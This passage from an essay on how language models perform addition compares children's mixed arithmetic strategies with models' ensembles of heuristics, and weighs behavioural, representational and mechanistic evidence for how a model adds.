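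The resemblance to Haiku is loose, because an experiment on bilingual adults is weak evidence of how a transformer combines its features. But it does show that mixing exact and approximate routes is no reason to deny that something can add, since most people mix them and can still add.

### What is different about models

One difference is how the methods work together. Siegler built a computer simulation of children's addition in which each problem is linked with different strengths to several answers. For example, 5+3 is linked to 8 but also to 6, 7 and 9. The simulation selects a method. If that method is recall, it retrieves one of these answers and gives it only if the link is strong enough. If the link is too weak, it selects a method again and may end up counting.

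The links resemble a language model's logits, but the simulation also has a minimum strength for answers and a slower method to use when memory fails. An ensemble of heuristics has neither within a forward pass, so if 85 is slightly ahead of 95, the model will probably write 85. A model that can write out its working could use column addition as its slower method, if something leads it to do so when support for its first answer is weak.

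Another difference is that people can change their methods while they work. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds addition problems over about 30 sessions. The children mostly counted from one, which is slow and error-prone for problems such as 24+3 and 2+23. Within two sessions after the researchers introduced such problems, the share of counting trials on which children counted up from the larger number rose from 15% to 65%. The children kept using this method when ordinary problems such as 7+4 returned. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so any new method it adopts for a hard sum lasts only for the text it is working on.

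Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from language models mainly in how they organize what they know. They call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorized text and shallow shortcuts to compact general procedures. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model develops, and many act at once without any central control that the researchers can see. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult each other.

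When many mechanisms contribute to an answer, the others can override the most reliable one. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. The researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content often overrode it. As a result, a model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises were absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". Similarly, a model could have a reliable carrying procedure for addition that a rule about familiar numbers sometimes overrides. Nobody has shown this for ordinary sums, but finding a good procedure in a model wouldn't rule it out.

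Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but they argue that people can override them and that they look for a few principles that explain many facts. That is why we trust someone who has succeeded at many different problems to handle the next one. A language model's broad success could come from a few general mechanisms or from many narrow ones, so they think that success warrants less trust.

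Siegler's work makes this contrast with people less sharp. His simulation learns to match methods to problems, much as children do, without any process that supervises the choice. Some children who had discovered how to count up from the larger number were also unaware that they were doing anything new. They said they had counted from one, although the researchers had heard them start at the larger number. This is similar to Haiku's claim to have carried the 1. A person can override a shortcut by writing out the columns to check a surprising answer, and a model can correct its first answer in the same way. The contrast is therefore clearest for answers a model gives in a single pass.

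The point about trust still seems right, for a simpler reason. Arithmetic tests were made for people, and we know a good deal about what people can do. Hardly anyone could memorize 10,000 sums or learn thousands of rules about ranges and remainders. So if a person gets a few dozen unfamiliar two-digit sums right, they have probably learned a method that also works for three digits. A network with billions of parameters could have learned the sums in other ways, so we would have to measure how well its success on short sums predicts its success on long ones.

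The findings don't affect whether we can trust a model on the kinds of problems it has been tested on. Someone who only needs two-digit sums can rely on Haiku without knowing how it produces them, but the mechanism matters when we want to judge how the model will do on problems outside the tested range.

### Ranking the evidence

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to weigh behaviour against other evidence by distinguishing three levels. It illustrates them with a psychological test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look and score its answer. At the representational level, they check whether a probe can read Maxi's belief from the model's activity, separately from where the chocolate really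 is. At the mechanistic level, they change the encoded belief and see whether the model's answer changes with it.

The same levels apply to addition:

| Level | Example from addition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | GPT-3 answered three-digit sums that had no match in its training data | Different mechanisms can give the same answers |
| Representational | Dalton's probes read carries from Olmo-3-7B | The model may not use what a probe can read |
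| Mechanistic | Llama3-8B lost more accuracy when Nikankin and colleagues disabled the heuristics that matched a problem | The result covers few models and kinds of problem |

Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest, but also the scarcest. It usually requires access to a model's weights, so most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks. In their overview of research on models that use tools and act on their own, they list no mechanistic evidence for any of the five abilities they discuss, from understanding language to consciousness.

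Their ranking is sensible as long as it isn't taken to mean that any mechanistic result outweighs any behavioural one. Behavioural tests can easily cover all 10,000 two-digit sums, whereas Anthropic published a detailed trace for only one. If we predicted from a circuit that a model would fail on sums with carries, and the model got every such sum right, we should doubt our account of the circuit. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend combining the levels, and they regard an ability as well supported when behaviour is robust and the model contains and uses the relevant information.

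The other proposal comes from Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026). In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, they criticize the *ascription fallacy*, the mistake of inferring from a machine's human-like performance that it works as people do. Their main example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on over ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on one of the central tasks, giving them a description of the task's structure but no special training. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

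Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a good fit to behaviour can't show which mechanism a system uses. Siegler's averaged times are an older example of the same problem. Instead of relying on behaviour alone, Da Pelo and colleagues use a "Minimal Cognitive Grid" with three scores: how far a system imitates the structure of human cognition instead of only its function, how general it is, and how well it matches human performance.

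The grid measures how human-like a system is, not whether it has a general method of addition. The small networks for modular addition give the right answer for every pair in their cycle, but they do it by turning numbers into waves, which is not how children learn to add. Grzankowski and colleagues mention a bias that the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf have described, in which people tend to treat any difference between a model's strategy and the human one as evidence that the model's strategy isn't general. A low score for human-like structure would therefore be little help in predicting which sums a model will get wrong.

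### Identifying the method directly

An argument by exclusion can fail if its list of alternatives is incomplete. Adding ensembles of heuristics improves the list, but there could always be another method that nobody has thought of. Evidence from inside a model can support a particular method directly, without ruling out every other one. For example, the ablations by Nikankin and colleagues are evidence that Llama3-8B uses the heuristics that match a problem. The model may also use other methods, probably including Fourier features.

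We then have to make a different inference, from the cases researchers have studied to those they haven't. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models on bare problems with numbers up to 300, and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three on sums of numbers up to 99. Even within one model, the method could change when numbers take up two tokens instead of one, or when a word problem leads the model to collect the numbers differently. Applying the findings to each new case requires new evidence, which can be as simple as checking whether the same neurons still matter.

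Outside researchers can't take even that step with many of the most widely used models, because the weights are not public. GPT-5.5, for example, gets nearly all four-digit products right without written working, but we have little idea how well it will do with five digits because we don't know its method.
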